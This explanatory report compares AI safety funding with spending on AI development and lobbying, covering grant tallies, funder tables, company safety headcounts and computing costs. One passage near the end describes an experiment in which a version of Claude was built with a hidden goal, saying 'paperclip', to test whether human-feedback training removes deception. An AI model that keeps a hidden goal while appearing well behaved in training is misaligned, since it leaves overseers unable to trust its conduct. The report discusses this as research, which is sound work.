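# How small is AI safety funding? Comparing it with spending on AI development and lobbying

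## The claim and the kinds of money it compares

AI safety funding is money for reducing severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence. Someone could use an AI system to build a biological weapon, a government or company could use one to take power, or people could lose control of the systems altogether. The money pays for technical research, tests of new models, policy work and training for newcomers to the field. Advocates often say this work receives about $100 million a year, and they compare that with the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies spend on building AI.

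A narrow count of AI safety funding includes only grants from philanthropic and similar funds for work on catastrophic risk from advanced AI. About $100 million is a reasonable estimate of that total for 2024, and funding has since grown several times over. The largest funder alone was on track in September 2026 to commit over $1 billion that year, up from $168 million in 2024, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. A broad count adds what AI companies, governments and universities spend on safety themselves.

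The other side of the comparison is AI acceleration spending, meaning money that goes into building or expanding AI systems, whatever the spender's motive. A cloud company that builds a data centre to meet customer demand counts as an acceleration spender, even if nobody there has an opinion on how fast AI should advance.

The $100 million figure for AI safety covers work on extreme risks. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, distinguish this work from AI ethics, a larger and more familiar field that deals with discrimination, transparency and the power of those who own the systems. They acknowledge that the two fields overlap. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a tally of grant databases, deliberately leaves out work on fairness, privacy, disinformation and jobs. If "AI safety" includes all these subjects, $100 million may well be far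 too low.

### One comparison, three conclusions

People draw three conclusions from the comparison: that safety work is neglected, that society has its priorities wrong, and that safety advocates are outspent in politics. Evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

A problem is neglected when it receives few resources relative to its importance, and donors treat neglectedness as a sign that extra money would do much good. *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, a profile of the problem for people deciding what to work on, described it as neglected because around $50 million went to reducing the worst risks from AI in 2020, compared with billions for making AI more capable. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, counts people instead. It estimates that about 1,000 people research how to make AI systems act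 as intended, or how to contain them if they do not, and calls this tiny compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars a year going into more powerful AI.

The argument assumes diminishing returns. The first researchers in a field take the most promising projects, leaving less promising ones for those who come later. 80,000 Hours models this by assuming that results grow with the logarithm of resources, so the value of one more dollar is proportional to 1/x, where x is the money already going to the problem. Under this model, if two problems matter equally and one has a hundredth of the other's money, the next dollar does a hundred times as much good on the less funded problem.

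That formula depends on x, which should include everyone already working on the problem, whoever pays them. It has no term for industry spending. So the neglectedness argument requires a broad count of safety money and a comparison with other problems, not with data centres. (Heavy investment in AI could still matter by bringing the risks nearer, but a forecast of AI progress would show that more directly than a ratio of budgets.) 80,000 Hours do compare problems, using rough sums of government and grant money: $1 billion a year for AI alignment and control, $10 billion for catastrophic pandemics, and $100 billion for climate change. The argument still holds at $1 billion, which is their upper estimate and ten times the usual figure of $100 million. The assumption of logarithmic returns is weaker, because a field short of experienced people can waste the next dollar however little has already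 been spent.

The comparison is sometimes used to raise money. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) is an appeal to people who can give at least $250,000 a year. It puts climate philanthropy at $9–15 billion in 2023 and estimates that this was about 20 times what philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for AI safety, several times the $100 million that others quote for the same year. The higher figure is surprising because fundraisers have good reason to make the field look poor.

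The charge that society has its priorities wrong is broader. On the podcast *Modern Wisdom*, Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, supported it with a figure he attributed to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Shortform's *AI Expert Warns* summarizes the figure as $2,000 spent on making AI more powerful for every $1 spent on making it safe. Industry spending does belong in this argument, but a lopsided ratio doesn't by itself show that the priorities are wrong. Airlines spend far more on aircraft and fuel than governments spend on accident investigators, and few people conclude from this alone that flying is dangerous, partly because the price of an aircraft already includes much of the safety work. Anyone who makes the charge against AI therefore has to count the safety work inside companies and needs some standard for how much safety spending would be right.

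*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (three orders of magnitude, or a factor of a thousand) bases such a standard on the value of lives. At $10 million per life, sparing someone a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000. One commenter objected that charities in poor countries save a life for about $5,000, roughly 2,000 times less, so the same reasoning would favour funding them first. Neither argument depends on how much is spent on AI development.

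The political conclusion, that AI safety advocates are outspent in efforts to influence lawmaking, depends on yet another set of records. A 2026 post on the blog The Counterfactual compares $105 million of federal lobbying by the AI industry in 2025 with $310,000 from the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group for AI safety. Research grants and chip purchases don't belong in this comparison, because a $50 million grant for studying the inner workings of AI models doesn't pay for lobbying. The comparison is uneven, though, since it sets an entire industry against a single group. It can also go out of date within months. In mid-October 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) described AI safety committees as "a major funding force" in that autumn's congressional elections.

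Some people quote the ratio without complaining about it. *About me and Manifund*, a note from the founder of a platform for funding charitable projects, gives the familiar figure of about 1,000 to 1 for 2025, then predicts that "vast torrents of money" will arrive for safety faster than the field's grantmakers can handle.

### Who gives and who spends

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. It also funds global health, farm animal welfare and other causes. Its main partner is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Most of the money the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Smaller organizations such as Longview Philanthropy and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund advise donors or pool their gifts.

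Many of these funders have roots in effective altruism, a movement that asks how a given amount of money or working time can do the most good. A group of Oxford academics gave the movement its name in 2011. According to Campos and Schiff, it joined an existing circle of writers and donors who had worried about machines more capable than humans since the early 2000s, and much of the AI safety field's early money and vocabulary came from this community.

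AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the most advanced models. They also employ safety researchers, so their budgets include both development and safety spending. Large technology companies, especially Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, pay for data centres and chips, which they use themselves and rent to others.

Lobbyists work for both camps. American tax law divides the nonprofits that employ them into two main types: 501(c)(3) charities, which may lobby only within limits, and 501(c)(4) advocacy groups, which may lobby freely and need not name their donors publicly. This is why research charities often have a separate "action fund".

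Political committees spend money on elections. One kind, the super PAC, may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give money to candidates. The best-known super PAC in this field is Leading the Future, which opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that it received $25 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife, and $50 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders. A rival, the Guardrails Alliance, formed to counter it. AI companies do not consistently side with Leading the Future. Brockman signed a voluntary safety agreement at the White House on behalf of OpenAI while his money was being used against candidates who favour regulation, and Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, which The Counterfactual places on the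 safety side.

### Grants, capex and campaign money

Suppose a foundation promises the fictional Harbour Institute $30 million over three years, starting in 2024. The money is a grant, so it is for a particular purpose and the institute does not have to repay it. The promise is a commitment, and the $10 million the institute receives each year is a payment. If the foundation's public database lists the whole grant under 2024, a count of commitments shows $30 million that year and nothing in the next two, even though the payments are equal. The institute may spend less than it receives, perhaps $6 million in the first year, because hiring takes time. Real grants also span several years. Coefficient Giving announced $68 million over three years, or about $23 million a year, for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

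Economists call an amount held at one moment a stock and an amount per year a flow. A hypothetical foundation that holds $2 billion in shares and gives away $80 million a year has a stock of $2 billion and a flow of $80 million. Only the flow is comparable to a company's yearly spending, but some of the new sums are enormous stocks. The Counterfactual puts the OpenAI Foundation's holding at $180 billion in equity. That figure is little guide to how much the foundation will pay out in any year, or for what.

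Capital expenditure, or capex, is company spending on long-lived assets. If a cloud company pays $12 billion for a data centre and its chips, that $12 billion is capex. The $1 billion a year it then pays for electricity and staff is operating cost. An AI start-up that sells $5 billion of new shares in an investment round has raised money but not yet spent any of it. When the start-up uses that money to rent the cloud company's computers, the rent is an operating cost for the start-up. Anyone who adds up the investment round, the rent and the capex counts some of the same computing two or three times.

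Federal lobbying spending covers direct contact with federal officials and the preparation for it. If a trade association pays a firm $400,000 to brief senators' staff on a bill and spends $2 million on television ads asking viewers to call their senators about it, only the $400,000 counts as lobbying spending.

Election spending is meant to influence which lawmakers are elected. If a billionaire gives $3 million to a super PAC, which spends it on advertisements supporting a House candidate, the total election spending is $3 million, because the gift paid for the advertisements. Journalists sometimes use the same name for such spending as for research grants, as in Curi's (2026) headline, *AI safety money floods into political races*, but a narrow count of safety grants excludes election spending.

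### What goes into a ratio

Any ratio of this kind can change with its numerator, denominator, year or purpose. For example, an advocate might divide $200 billion of capex in 2026 by $100 million of safety grants from 2024 and get 2,000 to 1. Replacing those grants with the over $1 billion of commitments for 2026 lowers the ratio to below 200 to 1, even with the same definition of safety. Some of those commitments will pay for work in 2027 and 2028, so counting only the money for work in 2026 would raise the ratio again.

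The same figure can refer to different things. Coefficient Giving expected to commit "over $1 billion" to AI safety in 2026. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that the organisation also directed "over $1 billion" to all its causes combined in 2025. The $1 billion in the comparison by 80,000 Hours is a rough upper estimate that includes government money.

The underlying records serve different purposes. Foundations publish grants to show whom they support, and they choose their own categories. Companies prepare accounts to show shareholders whether the business makes money, which doesn't necessarily require reporting what share of a new building will run AI. The law requires lobbying and election reports, and they cover the activities it names.

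The two sides of the ratio also don't move independently. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed to AI through their investments, as AI company employees and the OpenAI Foundation obviously are. A boom in AI shares raises both what companies can spend on data centres and what these donors can give away. A crash could shrink both and leave the ratio about the same.

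## Grant records: where the $100 million comes from

Stephen McAleese added up the grants that funders publish and got a total close to $100 million. He first posted his tally in 2023 and updated it in January 2025 with the grants he could find for 2024.

He defined AI safety narrowly, as research on risks from advanced AI, such as existential risks (human extinction or an equally permanent disaster). This excludes research on AI ethics or the effects on jobs. He then collected the grant lists on funders' websites and added up the grants that fitted his definition.

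Sorting the grants matters because most of these funders also support other causes. McAleese found $19.86 million of grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) in 2024 and classed $13.2 million of it as AI safety. The Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly made small grants to individuals and new projects, gave $5.4 million, of which he counted $4 million as AI safety. He estimated the amount for funders without a list of grants, such as the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI and also makes grants. FLI had published no summary for 2024, so he based his figure of $5 million on the grant programmes it had announced.

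| Source of the money | AI safety funding in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) | $63.6 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $13.2 million |
| National Science Foundation, a US government agency | $10 million |
| Superalignment Fast Grants, from OpenAI | $9.9 million |
| Future of Life Institute | $5 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $4 million |
| AI Safety Fund, from a group of AI companies | $3 million |
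| Manifund | $1.5 million |
| Other | $1 million |
| **Total** | **$111.2 million** |

Open Philanthropy accounts for 57% of the total, so the result depends heavily on how complete its grant list is, especially for large grants. Over the organization's history, its median AI safety grant was about $257,000 but the average was $1.67 million, which means that a few big grants make up much of the money. Missing a few dozen small grants would leave the total roughly right, but missing a single $20 million grant would put it off by nearly a fifth.

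People in the field have made counts like this for about a decade. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimated spending at $1.75 million in 2014, when almost all the work was done at two organizations, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. It put spending at $3.28 million for 2015 and $6.56 million for 2016, and gave "a very loose guess" of $10.5 million for 2017. McAleese's total for 2024 is about 17 times the 2016 figure. Some of that difference could come from the method, since the earlier count started from organizations' budgets and included a rough allowance for researchers inside companies.

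### Errors in the sum

The 2017 count also allowed for the delay between funders awarding grants and recipients spending the money, which a tally of grants tends to ignore. FLI awarded a round of grants in 2015, and *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* assumed that recipients spent none of the money that year, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later, partly because money takes months to get through a university's administration.

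Multi-year grants add to the problem. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated list of the field's funders, mentions a three-year grant of $25.6 million that Coefficient Giving made in 2025 to BlueDot Impact, which trains newcomers to AI safety. A tally by award date counts the full amount in 2025. When funding is growing quickly, this raises the latest year's total, because the tally adds more in future instalments of new grants than it leaves out in current instalments of older grants, which it counted in earlier years.

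Some grants also have to be returned. The FTX Future Fund gave about $32 million to AI safety projects between February and August 2022. Its backer, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, went bankrupt that November, and recipients had to return many of the later donations. McAleese therefore left out everything after 1 August.

Funders also give to each other, so the same dollar can appear twice. About 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money came from Open Philanthropy in 2022. If that share still held in 2024, $1.6 million of the fund's $4 million is also counted under Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy also contributed $5 million to the National Science Foundation's two-year, $20 million programme, so perhaps another $2.5 million appears twice. Double counting therefore accounts for about $4 million, or under 4% of the total.

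Company and government money affects the total more. The National Science Foundation spends public funds, OpenAI paid for the Superalignment Fast Grants, and the AI Safety Fund belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Without these three sources, McAleese's total drops from $111.2 million to $88.3 million. They should be included in an estimate of how much outside money researchers could apply for, but not in an estimate of how much donors give. Either way, the total excludes what companies spend on their own safety teams, which McAleese estimates separately.

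The largest errors probably come from grants that the tally misses. According to Manifund, SFF's chart shows that it gave $41 million in 2024, about twice the $19.86 million that McAleese found. SFF makes some faster grants outside its main rounds, which a count based on those rounds would miss, but they may not explain the whole gap. If two-thirds of the higher figure also went to AI safety, SFF's line in the tally would be about $27 million instead of $13.2 million.

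Public lists also keep changing after the year ends. Over two weeks in autumn 2026, the Long-Term Future Fund's recorded giving for that year rose from $0.3 million to $0.69 million because someone added seven back-dated grants. The fund's separate payout chart showed $1.52 million. The changes are larger at Coefficient Giving, where the 2025 total for one fund fell from $97 million to $85 million within two weeks, apparently because staff had changed the date or category of some grants.

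A reader of McAleese's post had forecast $189 million for 2024, which is $77.8 million more than McAleese's figure of $111.2 million. Most of the difference comes from what each person counted. The forecast included $30 million for AI companies and $20 million for the Foundation Model Taskforce, a British government body, neither of which is in McAleese's table. FLI accounts for $25 million of the remaining $27.8 million. The forecaster assumed that FLI could turn a $600 million gift of cryptocurrency into $300 million of cash and give it away over ten years, at $30 million a year. One commenter predicted that FLI would give away far less, and McAleese later estimated $5 million. The other differences nearly cancel out. For instance, the forecast was $16.4 million too high for Open Philanthropy but had no separate entry for OpenAI's $9.9 million of grants.

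### Coefficient Giving's own figures

Coefficient Giving reports $168 million for 2024, much more than the $63.6 million in McAleese's table. Its figure covers technical AI safety, security and field-building (recruiting and training people, and supporting the places where they work). The organization committed $351 million in 2025, and $352 million in August 2026 alone.

McAleese's figure for 2024, $63.6 million, is much lower than the $168 million, probably partly because of how the grants are categorized. Berger reports that the organization gave $46 million to technical AI safety in 2024. If that is part of the $168 million, the other $122 million went to security and field-building. McAleese's figure is much nearer to the technical one, so he may have counted most of the technical grants and only a small part of the rest. His definition is about research, and a grant for a student group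 or a conference might not fit it. The database might also list such a grant under another of the organization's causes, such as support for the effective altruism community.

Delays in publishing grants probably matter as well. McAleese made his update within weeks of the end of the year, when Coefficient Giving may not yet have published all its grants.

Grants that never appear in the database are a weaker explanation. Manifund found $324.3 million listed for 2025 under Coefficient Giving's main AI fund, while Coefficient Giving says it committed $351 million. That leaves at least $27 million, or 8%, unlisted, and an omission of that size would explain only a little of the gap for 2024. The unlisted share could be larger, because the database listed 189 grants for the whole fund in 2025, while Berger credits the technical team alone with more than 200.

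Replacing $63.6 million with $168 million raises McAleese's total to about $216 million, and using the higher figure for SFF raises it to about $230 million. So $100 million is a fair summary of what anyone could find in public grant lists soon after the end of 2024, but the funders' own accounts indicate roughly twice as much. Some of the extra money pays for work McAleese would have excluded, so the two totals don't measure quite the same thing. Even $230 million is far below the $450–750 million implied by Coefficient Giving's comparison with climate philanthropy.

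The 2026 figure somewhat surprised the organization's leadership. In March, Berger warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because staff might spend their time helping to start organizations that could use larger sums in 2027 and 2028. By September, the total was on course to almost triple. Grants had also become much bigger, and most of the grants over $20 million that Coefficient Giving has ever made for reducing global catastrophic risks, a category that includes biosecurity, date from 2026.

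Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organization for alignment research (research into making AI systems act as intended) led by Geoffrey Irving. This is more than McAleese's total for the entire field in 2024. Redwood Research, a technical lab that studies how to keep control of AI systems that might be working against their users, is to receive more than $70 million over two years. Twelve days after first speaking with Coefficient Giving, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman got an initial $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, though Coefficient Giving says a staff shortage still limits how fast it can expand.

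These three grants total at least $240 million, but none was in the public database when Manifund last checked, on 1 November 2026. The database listed 75 grants for the main AI fund that year, worth $240.6 million. Repeating McAleese's method on that list would therefore have found about half of the money that Coefficient Giving had already announced. Other grants may be in neither the database nor the announcements.

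### The other funders in 2026

Manifund also collects figures for other funders from their websites, job advertisements and private conversations. The amounts for 2026 are expectations, and many are guesses.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
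| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation, which pools money from donors in several countries | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons, a new platform for joint funding rounds | $0 | $45 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15 million | $40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10 million | $20 million |
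| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11 million |
| GTR AI Safety Fund, based in Berlin | no figure | about $10 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | $8 million |
| Transformative AI Fund, successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2 million | $4 million |

The columns add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Both sums are probably too high for a narrow count. For example, the $409 million for Coefficient Giving includes $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. That is one reason it exceeds the $351 million that Coefficient Giving reports.

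The figures expected for 2026 are even less certain. Longview's $200 million was a target on a recruitment page that it has since taken down. Macroscopic planned to give "up to" $100 million across all its interests, which include animal welfare. Astralis's figure is more certain, as it had raised more than $60 million by August. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalizing more than $130 million of grants for "AI resilience", but by November it hadn't published a list of recipients. Its programme covers biological and cyber defences and the effects of AI on young people as well as the safety of AI models, so a narrow count of AI safety funding would exclude some of the money. It is also unclear whether money from a foundation that owns a large stake in OpenAI should count as philanthropy in this comparison.

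Funding plans sometimes shrink or fall through. The Navigation Fund, technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb's foundation, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but this money seems not to have materialized, and the announcement is no longer on the fund's website. SFF's total for 2026 fell by about $1.4 million in two weeks as it revised its list of recommended grants.

Several funding lines overlap. Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. Dustin Moskovitz, the main source of Coefficient Giving's money, is also providing $29 million of SFF's 2026 round. He and Jaan Tallinn are both helping to fund Lightcone Commons. Manifund doubts that such overlaps change the overall picture much, which seems right because more than half of the 2026 total comes from one funder.

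Halving every entry except Coefficient Giving's would still leave a 2026 total of about $1.4 billion. The $100 million figure is therefore badly out of date, regardless of how the doubtful entries are treated.

### The critics' totals

Critics of the AI safety movement have used the same grant records to argue that it has too much money. In Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt wrote that effective altruist organizations had put half a billion dollars into an "AI Existential Risk" ecosystem since 2014. She named Open Philanthropy as the main source, followed by SFF, the FTX Future Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund.

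McAleese gives running totals for the same four funders: $336 million for Open Philanthropy, $53 million for SFF, $32 million for the FTX Future Fund and $10 million for the Long-Term Future Fund, a total of $431 million. Weiss-Blatt's definition is also nearly identical to his, and excludes "effects on labor market, fairness, privacy, ethics, disinformation, etc." in almost the same words and order. She may have used his tally or something derived from it. Either way, her half a billion dollars is a reasonable total for the money he was counting.

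The psychologist Steven Pinker calculated from her figure that donors could have saved 100,000 lives by spending the money on malaria prevention. This repeats the earlier objection about charities in poor countries, using the same cost of $5,000 per life.

Weiss-Blatt later raised her total to "over $1 Billion" in a post on X, saved in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*. She pointed out that two summaries of the public data, which gave totals of $500 million and $883 million, had left out $665 million belonging to FLI. Including it raised those totals to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion.

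That $665 million came as cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, the creator of Ethereum. (Weiss-Blatt's earlier article attributes nearly 90% of FLI's funds to Elon Musk, which can't be right if this gift is included.) People normally value such a gift at the market price of the tokens at the time, but the owner may get much less, because selling a large holding drives down the price. McAleese's reader, who started from $600 million, guessed that FLI could get about half of that. If the gift is counted as $300 million, Weiss-Blatt's lower total falls to $800 million and her higher one to about $1.2 billion, so whether the movement has received "over $1 billion" depends on which total she uses.

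Her sum also combines the $500 million that funders granted to other organizations with a $665 million gift that FLI received and could spend over many years. Manifund reports that FLI made eight grants in 2025, worth $7.08 million. At that rate even $300 million would last more than 40 years, although FLI also spends money on its own staff and campaigns. Some of the gift may already be included in the $500 million, because FLI has contributed to SFF's grant rounds.

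Critics and advocates broadly agree about how much money AI safety has received. The critics' $1 billion is a total accumulated since 2014, while the advocates' $100 million is an annual rate, which adds up to the same amount over ten years. The close match is partly luck, since more than half of the lower total of $1.165 billion is the FLI gift, and without it the average is only $50 million a year. Annual funding also grew from under $2 million in 2014 to over $100 million in 2024, which the average doesn't show. Both figures are out of date for 2026, as Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit in one year about as much as Weiss-Blatt attributed to the whole movement over a decade.

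In November 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, used her research to make a political accusation. Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a network of effective altruist billionaires who had spent $1 billion on what he called propaganda. As evidence that the spending had been effective, he cited polls in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought the benefits of AI outweighed its harms. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Sacks has since left the post and launched his own AI super PAC.

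The grant records support part of this. A few donors, above all Open Philanthropy, provide most of the money, and some recipients set out to influence opinion. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety organized a statement comparing the risk from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war, and the statement received worldwide press coverage. Techdirt reports that over 90% of the group's funding comes from Open Philanthropy.

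But Sacks's conclusion requires much more than this. The $1 billion includes technical research, training and (if one accepts the FLI figure) money that nobody had yet spent, so it is a poor estimate of spending on persuasion. The polls are also weak evidence for his conclusion, because China and the United States differ in their media, politics and recent economic growth, any of which could affect how people feel about a new technology.

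An Open Philanthropy spokesperson told Roytburg that the organization sees enormous potential in AI for science and economic growth, and supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on its unprecedented risks. In that reply, the spokesperson defended the purpose of the grants and didn't dispute the amount.

Matthew Adelstein, a college student who writes a well-known blog on effective altruism, answered the charge more directly. He said the hundreds of groups on Weiss-Blatt's map of the movement, which she sees as run from the top down, are more fragmented and less sinister than she and Sacks suggest. He also argued that a risk doesn't become less serious because some wealthy people believe in it, and that even AI developers put the chance of human extinction at a few per cent.

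His best point was that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, and much less about extinction. He gave Roytburg no survey to support this. But if he is right, the billion dollars is a poor explanation for public distrust, because McAleese and Weiss-Blatt both deliberately left work on bias and jobs out of their totals.

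## Staff counts and budgets: safety spending outside philanthropy

AI companies pay their own safety researchers, so the cost doesn't appear in grant records, and the companies don't publish it. In 2023, McAleese estimated it by multiplying the number of safety staff at four companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Conjecture, a London start-up) by their average salary, then doubling the result to cover the employers' other costs.

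Payroll taxes, health insurance and pensions typically add about 30% to a salary, and employers also pay for offices, travel and computing. To estimate the total, McAleese compared expenses with wages in the tax returns of two nonprofits. Total expenses were 1.6 times wages at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and 3.3 times at Redwood Research, so he used a multiplier of two as a rule of thumb. His estimate was $32 million a year, with a range of $19–54 million. At that multiplier, $32 million would include $16 million in salaries, enough for 80 researchers at $200,000 each.

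McAleese thought this estimate was probably too low, mainly because a company like OpenAI spends far more on computing than a nonprofit does. His formula ties computing costs to salaries, but the two are only weakly related. A researcher who trains large models can use computing worth many times their pay, while a colleague who writes policy papers uses almost none.

### Counting heads in 2026

Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, asked the leading AI companies for staff numbers that March. They declined, so she turned to Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people doing safety-related work. It found 373 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, or about 3.4%. Anthropic had 119 of them, according to the full column, which Mint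 reprinted as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*

The count could be too high. Glass.ai gave the companies the benefit of the doubt and included people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts and even participants in bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws). It also defined safety broadly, counting people who keep chatbots from worsening users' mental illness, although "AI safety funding" usually refers to work on more severe risks.

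It could also be too low, since a web search misses people whose profiles don't mention safety. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the numbers were too small, but none offered better ones. Anthropic said that safety work was spread across all its key teams and that 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose job is to reduce risks from advanced AI. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but it may well be true. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that the company had $33 billion of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and $6.6 million per employee over twelve months, which implies a workforce of at least 5,000. If one in ten worked mainly on safety, that would be 500 people.

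Olson concluded that investment in safety looked like a rounding error beside the money for making AI more powerful. Her headcount is weak evidence for that because it measures staff, not spending. She also mentions that about a dozen people in DeepMind's workforce of about 4,000 did most of its Nobel-winning work on protein folding. She meant this as an example of work that got more publicity than its staffing would suggest, but it also shows how much a small team can do.

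The Counterfactual puts the pay of most senior machine-learning researchers at the leading companies at $500,000 to $1 million. Putting these figures into McAleese's formula gives:

- 373 people × $500,000 × 2 = $373 million a year
- 373 people × $1 million × 2 = $746 million a year

That is 12 to 23 times his estimate for 2023, though the set of companies is slightly different and the definition of safety is looser. The pay figure is probably too high for a group that includes temporary fellows. Doubling it is also questionable, because office costs don't rise with pay. Adding only the 30% for taxes and benefits lowers the range to $242–485 million, excluding computing costs.

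### What the computing might cost

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, as The Indian Express reported in *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). At that rate, 1% of a year's computing costs $179 million. The formula gives almost exactly the same amount for Anthropic's 119 safety staff, assuming their average pay is $750,000. So if safety researchers use even a few per cent of the company's computing, an estimate based on the staff count leaves out most of its safety spending.

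Nobody outside the company knows the real share. Much of its computing serves customers, so a team could use a large part of the research computing but only a small part of the total.

In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a new team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, which was to find ways of controlling AI systems more capable than all humans combined. Half a dozen people told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for graphics processing units, the chips used to train and run AI models, even though the team's computing budget never came close to 20%.

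Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it. A later Fortune article (2024) named eight other researchers who had left, including co-founder John Schulman. The people who described the refused requests were anonymous and may have had a grievance, but their account fits Leike's public statement that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

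It is unclear how much OpenAI had promised. According to Quartz, one person said the company never settled whether it meant 20% or 5% a year for four years. For a company with Anthropic's current computing bill, those shares would be $3.6 billion and $0.9 billion a year.

Disbanding a team doesn't necessarily end its work. OpenAI later broke up its mission alignment team and moved the seven members to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. If they carried on with similar work under new titles, a count like Glass.ai's could lose them without any change in what they did. (The team's job was to promote OpenAI's stated mission, so a strict count might never have included it.)

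Some costs wouldn't appear in a safety budget. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. The company doesn't pay anyone for a delay, but it may lose sales. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, so losing 1% of that would mean losing $163 million.

### Work that makes a model both safer and easier to sell

Even with full access to a company's accounts, an outsider would have to decide which work counts as safety. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, is hard to classify.

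A language model first learns to predict text. If someone asks it a question at this stage, it may reply with five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers deal with this through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They pay people to judge the model's answers and use those judgments to train a second model, which scores answers the way the people would. They then train the first model to get high scores. The resulting model mostly does what users ask and refuses some dangerous requests, which makes it both safer and far easier to sell.

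Suppose a company spends $100 million on this training. It would have spent $90 million of that anyway to please customers. The other $10 million teaches the model to refuse help with biological weapons, which wins the company few sales. Its safety spending could then be $100 million or $10 million, depending on whether the $90 million counts.

The argument for $100 million is that the risk depends on what the company does, regardless of its reasons. If the definition of AI acceleration spending ignores motives, the definition of safety spending should too. The neglectedness argument also needs this wider count. McAleese himself listed RLHF among companies' contributions to AI safety.

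The argument against counting the $90 million as safety spending is that the company would have spent it even if nobody there cared about safety, so it isn't evidence of the company's priorities. The spending may also increase the risk, because a more useful product brings in money for building more powerful models. A commenter on McAleese's post similarly argued that AI companies fund this kind of research because useful AI needs some steering.

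There is also some doubt about how much the training improves safety. In 2023 Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* described an experiment by Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic. He was building a version of the company's model Claude with an open goal, to be helpful, and a hidden one, to say "paperclip" as often as possible, to see whether RLHF would remove the deception. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, cautioned him that RLHF might remove simple deception every time. If a model can learn to behave well in training while keeping a hidden goal, then some of the $100 million is spent on only making models appear safe.

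The $10 million figure is the better measure of what companies give up for safety. An estimate of how much useful work is already under way should also include at least part of the other $90 million. But anyone who counts that money as safety spending should subtract it from development spending before comparing the two.

A company could stretch the definition much further. Anthropic holds that safety research requires building advanced models, because researchers need something realistic to study. On that view, almost all of its computing budget could count as safety spending. That would make Anthropic one of the largest safety funders in the world, but the term would no longer distinguish safety from development.

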